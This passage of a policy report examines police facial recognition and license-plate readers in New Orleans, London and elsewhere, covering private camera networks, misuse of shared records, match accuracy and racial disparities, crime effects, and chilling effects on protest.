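### An ordinance and a private network

Unlike the English towns, New Orleans had a local law on facial recognition made by elected councilors. The council banned the technology in 2020, a month after a local news site revealed that the police had been using it despite years of denials, according to The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing*. In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4–2 to let the police request it in violent-crime investigations, as Police Magazine (2022) reported. The permitted uses grew through a public vote by councilors who were accountable to voters.

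The 2022 ordinance still barred the police from using facial recognition as a "surveillance tool" to track people in public. For each search, the police had to send a still image to a state center in Baton Rouge, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The police also had to report their searches to the council. Investigators complained that the process was slow and often produced nothing. By May 2025, according to police records, these searches had helped in one case that led to an arrest.

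Project NOLA, a nonprofit that former police officer Bryan Lagarde founded in 2009, offered a faster service. It connects cameras on homes and businesses to a control room that he runs. The network grew from around 1,500 cameras in 2015 to more than 5,000 by 2025, according to Current Affairs' *"AI-Powered" Surveillance Networks are Worse Than You Know*. The network's original purpose was to find footage of crimes, which didn't require facial recognition. Lagarde added facial recognition after a local woman left the group $87,000.

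The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) reported that, from early 2023, more than 200 cameras compared passing faces with a list of wanted people, and an app sent names and locations to officers' phones. Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34 arrests, a number that nobody could verify. At least four of the people arrested faced only nonviolent charges, although the ordinance limited facial recognition to violent crimes. The police included none of the cases in their mandatory reports to the council. Officers also left facial recognition out of their own reports on most of the arrests for which the police gave the Post detailed records.

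One investigation used the network for much more than replaying footage. A detective looking for a man who had snatched a cellphone sent Lagarde stills from a city camera. Lagarde searched by clothing, found earlier footage that showed the man's face more clearly, and used facial recognition to get a possible name. The detective checked the name against photographs on social media, recognized the man's tattoos and obtained an arrest warrant. Lagarde added the man to the watchlist. A few days later, facial recognition on a French Quarter camera triggered a live alert, and the police arrested him. He pleaded guilty to theft. The software may well have identified the right man, but the police report did not mention the face search or the alert, so his lawyer would have had little reason to challenge either.

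Some officials argued that the police had not broken the ordinance, since they neither owned the cameras nor had a contract with Lagarde. The district attorney, Jason Williams, said that a tip from Lagarde was no different from one from "Miss Johnson looking out of her window". This comparison resembles Ryberg's Mrs Aremac example and fails for similar reasons. Lagarde had 200 face-matching cameras and a database that Project NOLA put at more than 30,000 known and suspected criminals. Detectives also went to him with requests, which makes him seem more like an unofficial contractor than a passing witness. The law professor Ryan Calo called the arrangement a "shell game" that could let police avoid the legal duties that come with tracking someone, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

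The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, suspended the app alerts in April 2025, after the Post had begun requesting records. Project NOLA's staff still received the alerts, and Lagarde said they passed on suspects' locations to the police by phone, text and e-mail. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reported that a councilman proposed an ordinance to authorize live recognition but withdrew it in August. In December Lagarde said he was still sending the police "unsolicited" tips. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans police* reported that he had by then reopened the network to officers, though live alerts were still suspended.

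The latest detailed evidence comes from public records that privacy researcher Matthew Wollenweber obtained. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) cites e-mails in which officers were still sending photographs to Lagarde in November 2025 so that he could find suspects. One officer wanted footage from before a robbery that showed a man, already in custody, carrying a particular bag. The police department dismissed Wollenweber's complaints, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. Stanley infers that the practice continued into 2026. That is plausible, but the department has released no later records to him, so the e-mails establish it only up to November 2025.

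Wollenweber also says that no process governs who goes on the watchlist, and that staff have added people from social media because they appeared to associate with a suspected gang member. Lagarde says he is careful about privacy. He requires a case number for each police request, and the owners who host his cameras can unplug them. But a bar owner who unplugs a camera protects only the people outside that bar, and someone on the watchlist by mistake cannot turn the cameras off.

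### Shared records and private searches

License-plate readers often begin to serve a new purpose when someone in another town searches their records. A police department that buys readers from Flock can share its records with other departments, whose officers type in a reason when they search. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that an officer in Johnson County, Texas, had searched more than 80,000 cameras across the country for a woman and had written that she'd had an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety. Records that emerged in October showed his deputies had also opened a death investigation concerning the fetus. Towns in states where abortion is legal had bought some of those cameras, and their residents had no say in the search.

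404 Media also found more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible link to immigration. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that more than 50 agencies had run searches connected with protests. *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance* (Cavedon and Bondank-Harmon, 2026) says that Flock promised to read license plates and built a system that can track dissenters. The reasons officers typed for these searches show that a stolen-car database also serves purposes that many of the towns supplying it never discussed. Some of the searches may have been proper, since an officer may look for an assault suspect at a demonstration.

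Flock has responded that its customers own the data and decide whom to share it with. In August 2025 it nevertheless paused pilot programs with two federal agencies, after criticism that it had not been clear about them, and it introduced filters to block searches whose stated reasons break state law. These filters depend on officers entering their real reasons, so an officer who writes "investigation" instead of "immigration" gets past them.

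Officers with private motives have an even stronger reason to give a vague answer. In Sedgwick, Kansas, a police chief used Flock's readers more than 200 times to follow the cars of his former girlfriend and her new boyfriend. His login was valid, and the system worked as designed. In early November, Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026), a surveillance news digest, listed three officers facing charges or indictments over alleged misuse of license-plate readers. It also reported that the University at Buffalo had paused a test of Flock's readers after suspending police employees. Prosecutions reveal only the searches that somebody noticed, so they are a poor measure of how common the abuse is. San Jose's records were searched nearly 2.5 million times in six months, and if even one search in 10,000 were improper, there would have been about 250 improper searches.

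Crow's Nest, citing a TechCrunch article, reports that at least ten local governments had moved to curb or drop Flock's cameras since the summer of 2026. A town that cancels its contract stops supplying new records, but its residents still pass other towns' license plate readers when they drive elsewhere. Some opponents have instead challenged the readers in court on constitutional grounds.

### Does later misuse count against the first camera?

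Stanley argues that if cities come to accept live facial recognition, somebody "will inevitably" abuse it, even if the police now use it only against crime. Critics in New Orleans similarly argued that infrastructure is easier to expand once it exists, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*. On this view, a council that approves a harmless pedestrian counter should also consider what later councils may do with the cameras.

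That is reasonable, but a prediction of creep does not settle the matter. Let b be the net benefit of the first use and h the net harm of the later one. Let p be the chance of the later use if the city installs the cameras, and q the chance if it does not, since a city that refuses counting cameras this year may buy face-matching ones the next. The risk of creep outweighs the first use only when

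(p − q) × h > b.

Suppose b is 10 and h is 50, both invented values. If the cameras raise the chance of the later use from 30 to 40 percent, the expected harm is 5, which is less than b, so the city should install them. If they raise it from 10 to 40 percent, the expected harm is 15, which is more than b, so the city should not. People will also disagree about h, because it must account for the missing people whom the later use finds.

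"Inevitably" is too strong. Stanley himself notes that Chicago and Detroit invested in live facial recognition but never turned it on, because officials realized how much opposition it would meet. Hong Kong's committee removed the cameras from its lampposts in 2019, although police cameras arrived later. The well-known cases also give a skewed picture, because reporters investigate cameras that acquired new uses and seldom write about those that kept counting cars. Nobody knows what share of systems acquire new uses, so p is a guess for any particular city. The cases give better evidence about what raises p: a function already built into the camera, a police force that wants to use it, and the lack of an outside body that has to agree.

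Defenders of the cameras reply that a city can judge each use separately. It can allow searches for missing children, forbid searches for protesters, and punish officers who break the rule. Kirkpatrick took this position when she proposed that New Orleans run its own live system and ban its use to identify people at protests. "Can you have the technology without violating and surveilling?" she asked. "Yes, you can." They are right that one bad use does not make every other use bad. Refusing all cameras because someone might misuse them would also mean giving up searches like the one that found the missing person in Hong Kong.

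But judging each use separately means someone has to judge the new use before it begins, and in most of these cases the public had no chance to. Preston and North Tyneside enabled facial recognition without asking residents. The Hong Kong government announced it years ahead, but the police approve their own searches. The towns that shared plate records approved access once, and officers elsewhere then decided thousands of times what to use the records for. New Orleans is the hardest case for the argument for separate judgment, because its council did judge the uses separately and wrote the distinction into law, but officers obtained the forbidden service from a private supplier. Audits and local approval rules might have caught this sooner.

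Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana argues that if New Orleans built its own system, the state or federal government could demand to use it, whatever the city's ordinance said. Better local enforcement would not solve this problem. If it happened, state or federal officials who had not made Kirkpatrick's promise about protests would decide whether to keep it.

The argument that surveillance equipment will be turned to other uses is therefore strongest against equipment that needs only a new setting or login to identify people, and much weaker against equipment that cannot identify them. A city that wants only to count pedestrians can use heat sensors, like those Hong Kong's committee recommended in 2019, which record no faces for a later government to search.

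## How often is the software right, and who bears its mistakes?

A city choosing between heat sensors and cameras that recognize faces needs to know what face recognition would achieve and how often it would be wrong. London has unusually detailed figures on both. For each live facial recognition session, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) publishes the watchlist length, the match threshold, the estimated number of faces scanned and the outcomes of the alerts.

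### Six months in Croydon

The Met has used live facial recognition in its operations since 2020, mostly from vans parked in busy streets. Garbett (2026), in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, counted 23 deployments in 2023 and 231 in 2025. Zoë Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly and wants the force to stop using the technology.

From October 2025 to March 2026 the Met tried a new approach in Croydon, south London, fixing cameras to lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. Officers monitored the pictures remotely, but the cameras ran only while other officers were on the street to respond. The force drew up a new watchlist no more than 24 hours before each session and deleted it afterwards.

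The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras. Officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations. The system produced one false alert, and officers briefly stopped that person before letting them go. Those arrested included a man wanted for rape, a man wanted for more than six months for voyeurism and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for over 20 years. Another 37 arrests were for breaching court-imposed conditions.

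The force did not publish a full list of offenses for the pilot. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) summarizes the nearest substitute, the force's annual report for all of London. Live facial recognition led to 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. Of those arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts, 347 were wanted by the Met, and 85 had breached conditions, with some people evidently counted twice. More than a quarter of the arrests involved violence against women and girls. Garbett objects that police use the technology mainly to arrest people for theft rather than violent crime.

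The pilot's headline figures also leave out the total number of alerts. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) includes alert counts for the second half of the pilot, from January to March 2026. In those months, the force held 12 sessions on Croydon's high street, scanned about 262,000 faces and received 161 alerts. One was false, and officers could not confirm three others. The force does not mark which sessions used the lamppost cameras, so these figures may not match the pilot's exactly.

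Of those 161 alerts, 89 led to an arrest, 14 to some other action and 57 to no action. The software had almost always recognized the right person, but more than a third of the alerts led to no action because the watchlists include people whom the police want to check rather than arrest. Jacques describes a case in which cameras in Lewisham identified a registered sex offender whom a court had forbidden to hide his browsing history. He went to prison because officers found that he was using a private browsing app, but they would have let him go if he had obeyed the order.

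Garbett counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 without taking further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. Her figure may be somewhat high, because an alert can end in "no action" without anyone being stopped. She also points out that courts made many of these orders before live facial recognition was common and may not have expected them to lead to repeated stops in the street. The police could answer that these orders give victims little protection if nobody checks them.

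Arrest totals can also make the software look less accurate than it is. Even when the camera identified someone correctly, prosecutors may drop the case or still be considering it. Live facial recognition in Croydon led to 249 arrests between the start of 2024 and January 2026, and 193 of those people had been charged or cautioned. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) inferred from this that the cameras had not identified a criminal in almost a quarter of cases.

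### From Croydon to Oxford Street

In January 2026, the Metropolitan Police promised to evaluate its live facial recognition pilot in Croydon and said it had no plans to extend the pilot to other areas (*100 arrests following new live facial recognition pilot in Croydon*). Five months later, the force set out a plan for similar cameras across the West End and Soho by December, and in more of London from 2027 (*Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*). It intends to move them as crime patterns change. Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*, reported that there would be dozens of cameras, scanning hundreds of thousands of faces a day. Those on Oxford Street, London's busiest shopping street, were due to start in December 2026, according to Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026).

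The force had already tried the technology there several times that year. Four of those sessions were at Oxford Circus, and they went rather differently from the ones in Croydon.

| | Croydon high street, January–March 2026 | Oxford Circus, February–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 12 | 4 |
| Faces scanned | 262,000 | 152,000 |
| Alerts | 161 | 38 |
| Confirmed false alerts | 1 | 0 |
| Arrests | 89 | 14 |
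| Faces scanned per arrest | 2,900 | 10,800 |
| Minutes per arrest | 34 | 93 |

Police at Oxford Circus scanned nearly four times as many people for each arrest as police in Croydon did. Fourteen arrests are too few for a precise comparison, but a plausible reason for the gap is that Oxford Street draws shoppers and tourists from many places, and few of them are on a London watchlist. The Met is allowed to send cameras to an area of a few hundred meters if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the police district. A street with many pickpockets meets that test, but the cameras can find only the pickpockets already on the watchlist. The arrests in Croydon are therefore a poor guide to what the same cameras will achieve in the West End.

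### The share of alerts that are correct

When an alert sounds, the officer needs to know how likely it is to be right. Let p be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, d the detection rate (the share of those people whom the software recognizes) and f the false alert rate (the share of everyone else whom it wrongly flags). Then

share of alerts that are correct = (p × d) / (p × d + (1 − p) × f).

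The top line is the number of people on the list who set off an alert, and the bottom line is that number plus the number of people who set one off by mistake.

In Croydon, f was about 1 in 262,000, based on the Met's figures. Nobody knows d, because nobody counts the wanted people who walk past unrecognized. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) provides the best available figure, from the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Met's software. Actors and police cadets walked through the crowd at five real deployments in London and Cardiff, and the software recognized them 89 percent of the time at a threshold of 0.6. The Met used a threshold of 0.64 in Croydon, which probably lowers detection a little, but 89 percent is a reasonable assumption.

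If the 160 alerts not confirmed as false represent 89 percent of the watchlisted people who passed, about 180 such people passed and the cameras missed 20 of them. That makes p about 1 in 1,460. The table keeps the crowd, the watchlist and the detection rate the same and changes only the false alert rate.

| False alert rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 262,000 (observed in Croydon at 0.64) | 160 | 1 | 99% |
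| 1 in 3,500 (laboratory result at 0.6, adjusted to a list of about 17,000) | 160 | 75 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 (upper limit suggested in police guidance) | 160 | 262 | 38% |

The College of Policing, which issues guidance to British forces, suggests keeping the false alert rate below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. The last row uses that limit. Software at the limit would raise no alert for 99.9 percent of innocent passers-by, but most of its alerts would still be wrong. The crowd has about 1,460 other people for every wanted person, and they would set off about 1.5 false alerts on average, while the wanted person would set off at most one correct alert.

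When a smaller share of passers-by are wanted, a smaller share of alerts are correct, even if the software performs equally well. Suppose only 1 passer-by in 100,000 is wanted. Among a million people, the cameras would find about nine of the ten wanted people. At Croydon's false alert rate, they would also flag about four innocent people, so only about 70 percent of the alerts would be correct.

The total number of errors depends on how many people the police scan. POST, the British Parliament's science and technology research office, reports that 2,067 of the Met's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. The other ten were false, out of more than three million faces scanned, which gives the error rate of 0.0003 percent that the force quotes. About 0.5 percent of alerts were false, which is a more useful figure for an officer looking at one. If the West End cameras scanned 300,000 faces every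 day, an assumed figure, an error rate of 0.0003 percent would mean about one false alert a day and more than 300 a year.

Errors are becoming somewhat more frequent as the Met scans more people. Its records list at least 17 confirmed false alerts between January 6 and October 16, 2026. All occurred at a threshold of 0.64, at which the laboratory's test had produced none. A test with a few hundred people can show that errors are rare but cannot rule them out among millions.

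### Shaun Thompson's stop

In February 2024, live facial recognition near London Bridge station wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, as a wanted man. He was on his way home from a shift with Street Fathers, a volunteer group that tries to keep young people away from knife crime. By his account, police held him for more than 20 minutes, asked for his fingerprints, and let him go only after he showed them a picture of his passport. Inside Croydon quotes him calling the technology "stop and search on steroids". He later challenged the Met's policy in the High Court and lost.

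An officer is supposed to compare the two faces before stopping anyone, and in Thompson's case that check failed. More accurate software may make such failures harder to correct. If 99 alerts in 100 are right, an officer has good reason to doubt a man who says his alert is wrong, since some wanted people will say the same. The innocent person then has to prove who he is, and not everyone carries a passport or a photograph of one.

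Thompson's stop seems to have been worse than most. The software wrongly flagged ten people in 2024–25. According to Jacques, officers did not stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert. Outsiders have trouble checking how such stops go, because police don't have to keep a record when they stop and speak to someone. Garbett asked whether people who were stopped could at least get a note telling an employer why they were late. The mayor of London replied only that there was no such requirement.

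Missed matches also do harm, though it is harder to identify who is harmed. If the assumed detection rate is right, about 20 people on the watchlist walked past the Croydon cameras unnoticed in three months, and some may have gone on to hurt someone. Raising the threshold protects people like Thompson, but it also means more missed matches and more risk to those potential victims.

### Differences by race and age

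The laboratory also tested whether the Met's software treats groups equally, and found that this depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.6, the detection rate ranged from 83 percent for people under 20 to 93 percent for those aged 42 and over. Part of that gap is probably because the youngest volunteers tended to be shorter and came on the busiest day, so other people hid them from the camera. Differences in detection between ethnic groups and between men and women were small enough to be due to chance.

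To measure false alerts, Mansfield compared the volunteers with a list of about 178,000 faces, roughly ten times as long as an operational watchlist, so that rare errors would show up. At a threshold of 0.6, seven volunteers had false matches, with no statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.58 and 0.56, significantly more Black volunteers than Asian or white ones had false matches. The Met's present threshold is therefore above the levels at which the test found a significant difference, but lowering it slightly would bring it into that range. Seven people are also too few to rule out a moderate difference at 0.6.

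The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested a different product on the same volunteers and videos and found a similar pattern.

| Corsight threshold | Result with a watchlist of 18,000 |
|---|---|
| 50 | Significant differences in false alerts by ethnicity and gender; the worst-affected group exceeds 1 in 1,000 |
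| 55 | 89% detection; 1 false alert in 5,700; no significant difference between groups |
| 63 | No false alerts observed |

Camera location affected detection slightly more than the volunteers' age, gender or ethnicity did. At a threshold of 55, Corsight's software recognized 93 percent of the volunteers in videos from Piccadilly Circus, the best location, and 84 percent in videos from Oxford Street, the worst. The Met uses NEC's software instead, but the result suggests that faces are hard to recognize on Oxford Street.

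Outside the laboratory, eight of the ten people whom the Met's system wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. On a simple test that assumes everyone scanned ran the same risk of being wrongly flagged, the imbalance is not significant only if about half or more of the people scanned were Black. If half were Black, chance would produce eight or more Black people among ten about 5.5 times in 100, just above the usual threshold of 5 in 100. If a third were Black, it would do so only about 3 times in 1,000.

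Black Londoners can also suffer more false alerts without any fault in the software. If the police scan one group twice as often as another, that group will face twice as many false alerts at the same error rate. The London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* shows that in 2024 the Met often used the technology in places with many Black residents, such as Northumberland Park (36 percent) and Deptford High Street (34 percent). An innocent person is also more likely to resemble someone on a watchlist that contains many people of the same ethnicity, age and sex. A force that wants to reduce the imbalance therefore has to examine where it scans and who is on its watchlists, as well as its threshold.

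The largest known racial differences in the error rates of British police software are in retrospective facial recognition. In 2025 the National Physical Laboratory tested the program that forces use to search the Police National Database. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, the program wrongly returned a match in 5.5 percent of searches for Black people, 4.0 percent for Asian people and 0.04 percent for white people. The Morning Star adds that these rates apply at a lower setting of the software. At that setting, a search for a Black person who was not in the database was more than 100 times as likely to produce a false match as the same search for a white person. These rates cannot be compared directly with the Met's 0.0003 percent, which comes from a different program, used for live scanning at a different threshold.

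Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of the problem only that November. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The Met's retrospective software did far better in Mansfield's test. It put the right person at the top of the list in every search, for every ethnic group. But everyone he searched for was in the database, and the software used no match threshold. Without a threshold, a search for someone who is not in the database still returns the most similar faces, all of them belonging to the wrong people. The test did not measure the risk that one of them would be mistaken for the person sought.

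### Bags, crowds and fires in France

Behavior detection doesn't need to identify anyone, so its mistakes usually waste staff time rather than expose a named person to suspicion. France tested it on a large scale around the 2024 Paris Olympics, under a temporary law that excluded facial recognition. The police and the public transport operators SNCF and RATP connected software to existing cameras to detect a fixed set of situations. An official committee led by Christian Vigouroux, a senior administrative judge, reported in January 2025 that performance varied widely with the use, the operator and the position of the camera.

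The software worked best at detecting people who entered closed areas or moved against the permitted direction of travel. Both rules can be drawn as a line or zone on the picture, so the software only has to notice a person in the wrong place. It measured crowd density less consistently and had trouble counting people when very many were in view, which is when a station manager most needs the count. It also had difficulty detecting sudden crowd movements, partly because it is hard to specify in advance what a dangerous one looks like.

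The software detected abandoned objects, falls and fires poorly. In SNCF's stations, it sent 270 alerts for abandoned objects, and 62 percent of them were false. It mistook things such as benches and cleaning equipment for luggage. Only 21 alerts, or about 8 percent, were useful to staff. The other 80 or so correctly identified an object that somebody had put down, but nobody needed to do anything about it.

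The formula for Croydon helps explain these results. Abandoned bags and fires are rare compared with the harmless objects and lights that resemble them, so even a fairly good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Detecting entry into a closed tunnel is easier because almost anyone there is worth an alert. The number of useful alerts is also a poor measure of what the software missed. To measure that, someone would have to watch the same hours of video and note every abandoned bag, or stage incidents and count how many the software caught.

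### Do the cameras reduce crime?

The Met reports that crime in the Croydon pilot area fell by 10.5 percent compared with the same six months a year earlier, and that offenses of violence against women and girls fell by 21 percent. These figures are weak evidence that the cameras reduced crime, because the force published no comparison with a similar area that had no cameras. Suppose, for example, that crime in similar areas fell by 8 percent over the same months. The cameras could then account for only the remaining 2.5 percentage points.

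The force also chose Croydon because crime there was high, and places chosen when crime is high often improve on their own. Extra officers were on the street during every session and may have deterred crime themselves. Facial recognition vans had been visiting Croydon since 2024, so the earlier period also included some use of the technology. A total of 173 arrests, at one every 35 minutes, implies that the cameras ran for about 100 hours, or a little over 2 percent of the six months, though they could still have reduced crime by helping police arrest prolific offenders.

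The Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, gave facial recognition some of the credit for London's murder rate in 2025, the lowest on record, with 97 murders, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. He also credited detectives' skill and action against organized crime. The murder totals don't show how much each of these contributed.

Researchers have studied ordinary CCTV much more carefully. *CCTV Surveillance for Crime Prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined 76 evaluations from four decades, each comparing an area with cameras to one without. Crime fell by about 13 percent in the areas with cameras relative to the others. The effect was largest in car parks, and there was no significant effect on violent crime. Cameras reduced crime more when staff watched them actively and when cities combined them with other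 measures, such as better lighting. This gives some reason to hope that software that watches constantly would help, although the lighting may explain part of the reduction.

Most of those evaluations share a weakness, because officials choose where cameras go and tend to pick places where crime is already changing. *Surveillance Cameras and Crime* (Alexandrie, 2017) therefore reviewed only randomized trials and natural experiments, in which something other than the local crime trend decided where cameras went. Crime fell by 24 to 28 percent on streets and in city subway stations, but parking facilities showed no benefit. The two reviews agree that cameras can reduce crime in some places but disagree about car parks, so an average result may not apply to a particular city's streets.

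For police facial recognition, the most ambitious study is *Police Facial Recognition Applications and Violent Crime Control in U.S. Cities*, by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues (2024). They followed 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 and compared changes in violent crime rates in cities whose police had adopted the technology with changes in cities whose police had not yet. Adoption was associated with lower rates of serious violence and homicide. This comparison accounts for fixed differences between cities and trends common to all of them, but a police force that buys facial recognition may be improving its detective work in other ways at the same time. The purchase date also does not show how often officers used the software. American police in those years mainly searched for suspects after a crime, so the result offers little guidance on scanning shoppers as they pass.

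Even the simpler question of whether the cameras are a good use of police time has no public answer. Garbett asked what the Met's deployments cost and how many officers attend them. The force said it could not give exact numbers, and the mayor said that nobody collated specific costs. If ten officers had worked throughout the Croydon pilot's 100 hours, each arrest would have taken about 6 hours of police time, and with 30 officers it would have taken about 17. Without staffing figures, nobody outside the force can tell whether detectives sent to find the same people at their homes would have done better.

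## Do watched people change their lawful behavior?

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful acts because they are, or may be, watched. This includes a peaceful marcher who stays home because of surveillance, even if no camera ever records her, but not a pickpocket who is scared off. London's Metropolitan Police counts the people it arrests with facial recognition, but nobody counts the people who see its warning signs and take another route. Some of them may be fugitives. Others have done nothing wrong and dislike having their faces scanned, and one of them might have been on her way to a political meeting.

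### Why people hold back

Suppose a nurse is considering joining a march against her government's health policy and knows that cameras near the station will scan her face. She may stay home because she fears punishment, whether from a court or from someone else. *Surveillance, Democracy, and Protest in a Time of Climate Crisis* (Hadjimatheou, 2023) describes how companies in Britain blacklisted union organizers and environmental campaigners with the help of information the police had given them. Some of those listed could not find work for decades.

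A protester may also stay home because she is unsure of the rules. In the Metropolitan Police's May 2026 briefing, *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London*, a senior officer said the force was discussing protest language with prosecutors, and that they were reconsidering some phrases prosecutors had previously thought fell short of a crime. A protester who can't tell which phrases are illegal will probably avoid some legal ones too.

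The legal scholar Jonathon Penney thinks fear of legal penalties explains too little of why watched people change their behavior. In *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), he argues that people who feel watched tend to conform to what they think others expect of them. A nurse might skip a march because her colleagues would find it odd, even though she is certain nobody would punish her. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder worry among people who expect no particular harm but would rather not attract the state's attention.

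These causes need different remedies. A believable promise not to punish marchers would help someone who fears arrest, and a clearer law would help someone who is unsure what she can legally shout. Neither would help much if someone dislikes being seen.

All of these causes depend on what people believe about a camera, which may differ from what it can do. According to *Power and Protest* (Zalnieriute, 2024), people in Hong Kong broke smart lampposts during the 2019 protests because they thought the lampposts contained facial recognition, though officials had promised they did not. In New Orleans, face-matching cameras sent alerts to police for about two years while hardly anyone knew about them, so they can have deterred very few people. Secret surveillance may do serious harm, but it has a chilling effect only once people suspect it.

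### Counting people who stay away

Murray and colleagues quote the legal scholar Daniel Solove on why chilling effects are hard to measure. Nobody can know for certain what people would have said or done without surveillance, so the main evidence is often a person's own word that she held back. If courts accept that word without question, anyone can claim a chilling effect, but if they insist on firmer proof, they may be asking for evidence that nobody can produce.

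Attendance figures rarely show whether cameras keep people away from a protest. Suppose an annual march draws between 8,000 and 12,000 people, depending on the weather and the news. If cameras keep away 500 people in a year when 10,000 would otherwise have come, the turnout of 9,500 looks normal. But those 500 may not be a random sample. Hadjimatheou reports that activists see particular risks for people with insecure immigration status, people on probation, and those with reason to fear police racism or brutality. A march for migrants' rights could therefore lose many of its migrant participants without a noticeable drop in turnout.

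Protest can grow even as surveillance spreads. Aboulafia (2025), in *Surveillance Tech Heightens Chilling Effects for Disabled Protestors*, notes that the United States may have seen more protests in 2025 than ever before. The "No Kings" demonstrations that October reportedly drew seven million people to more than 2,700 events. Cameras clearly had not made mass protest impossible, but these totals don't rule out a deterrent effect, since anger at the government may have brought out far more people than surveillance kept at home.

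Aboulafia is concerned about disabled protesters, whom an overall total would hide. Many of them wear masks because infections are especially dangerous to them, and more than a dozen US states have some kind of anti-mask law. Companies now advertise software that recognizes masked faces or identifies people by how they walk. It is unclear how well these products work, but someone with an unusual gait could be easier to pick out of a crowd. Aboulafia concedes that there may not be extensive evidence of how such tools affect protesters.

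A convincing test would announce cameras at some randomly chosen marches and compare their turnout with that of the others. None of the studies described below did this. Some compared places with more and less surveillance, which let them cover thousands of protests, but the places may differ in other ways. Others measured behavior before and after people learned of surveillance, but other news may also have changed what people did. Interviews can reveal people's reasons but not how common those reasons are.

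Murray and colleagues worry that this uncertainty biases official decisions, because security agencies can describe successful operations to a court, but when people stay silent there is nothing to describe. They are right that a harm can be large even if it is hard to count, but the difficulty of counting it is not evidence that it is large.

### A model of the choice

*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest, 2025) models when fear of punishment should change what a person does. The model has one authority, such as a government or an employer, and many individuals. Each individual has a level of desired dissent, δ, between 0 and 1, and chooses how much to express, a, from 0 to δ. Each also has a boldness, β, which is how much she cares about acting on her views compared with avoiding punishment.

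The authority has three settings. Its tolerance, τ, is the most dissent it leaves unpunished. Its severity, ψ, is the size of the punishment, and its surveillance, ν, runs from 0 to 1. The chance that it observes an act is

ν + (1 − ν) × a,

so louder dissent is easier to notice even without any surveillance. The individual's payoff is

β × (1 − δ + a) − punishment.

She does best when she expresses everything she wants to and escapes punishment. If the authority punishes every observed act above its tolerance equally, she has only two sensible options. She can limit herself to τ, or she can accept the risk and go all the way to δ. The second option is better when

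β × (δ − τ) > ψ × [ν + (1 − ν) × δ].

The left side is what she gains by acting on her views, and the right side is the punishment she should expect.

Suppose the nurse's march scores 0.5 on this scale and signing a petition scores 0.1, the most the authority tolerates. Her boldness is 2 and the severity is 1.2. Marching instead of signing is then worth 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 to her.

| Surveillance | Chance of being observed | Expected punishment | Gain from marching | What she does |
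|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.80 | Marches |
| 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.80 | Signs the petition |

Her opinions and the penalty are the same in both rows, so only the better surveillance keeps her at home. She looks to an observer like someone who never cared enough to march.

If the authority tolerated marches, with τ at 0.5 or above, she would march at any level of surveillance. In this model, watching people has no effect unless they expect punishment to follow. The model also works when people only estimate the authority's settings. A nurse who wrongly believes that her government punishes marchers will behave the same way as one whose government does, so a democracy can deter lawful protest without intending to.

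Punishment can also grow with the offense. In that case, people may go part of the way, expressing more than the authority tolerates but less than they would like. The best choice for someone in this position is

a = ½ × [τ + (β − νψ) / ((1 − ν)ψ)].

If severity is 3 and the nurse's other numbers stay the same, her level of expression would fall from 0.34 when surveillance is 0.2 to 0.13 when it is 0.6. She might attend a rally but leave her placard at home, or share a post about it without going. A study that counted only attendance would miss such changes.

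Daymude and colleagues also simulated an authority that learns. It governs 100,000 people and starts with moderate settings. Each round, it changes one setting slightly and keeps the change if it lowers the combined burden of dissent and punishment. In one typical run, the authority first becomes more tolerant because punishing nearly everyone would be too great a burden, then gradually becomes stricter. Most people gradually dissent less, while the boldest hold out until penalties rise further. By round 5,000 there is almost no dissent and hardly any punishment. However, when people were bold enough and their desire to dissent was moderate, the authority almost never reached this outcome and ended up tolerating nearly everything.

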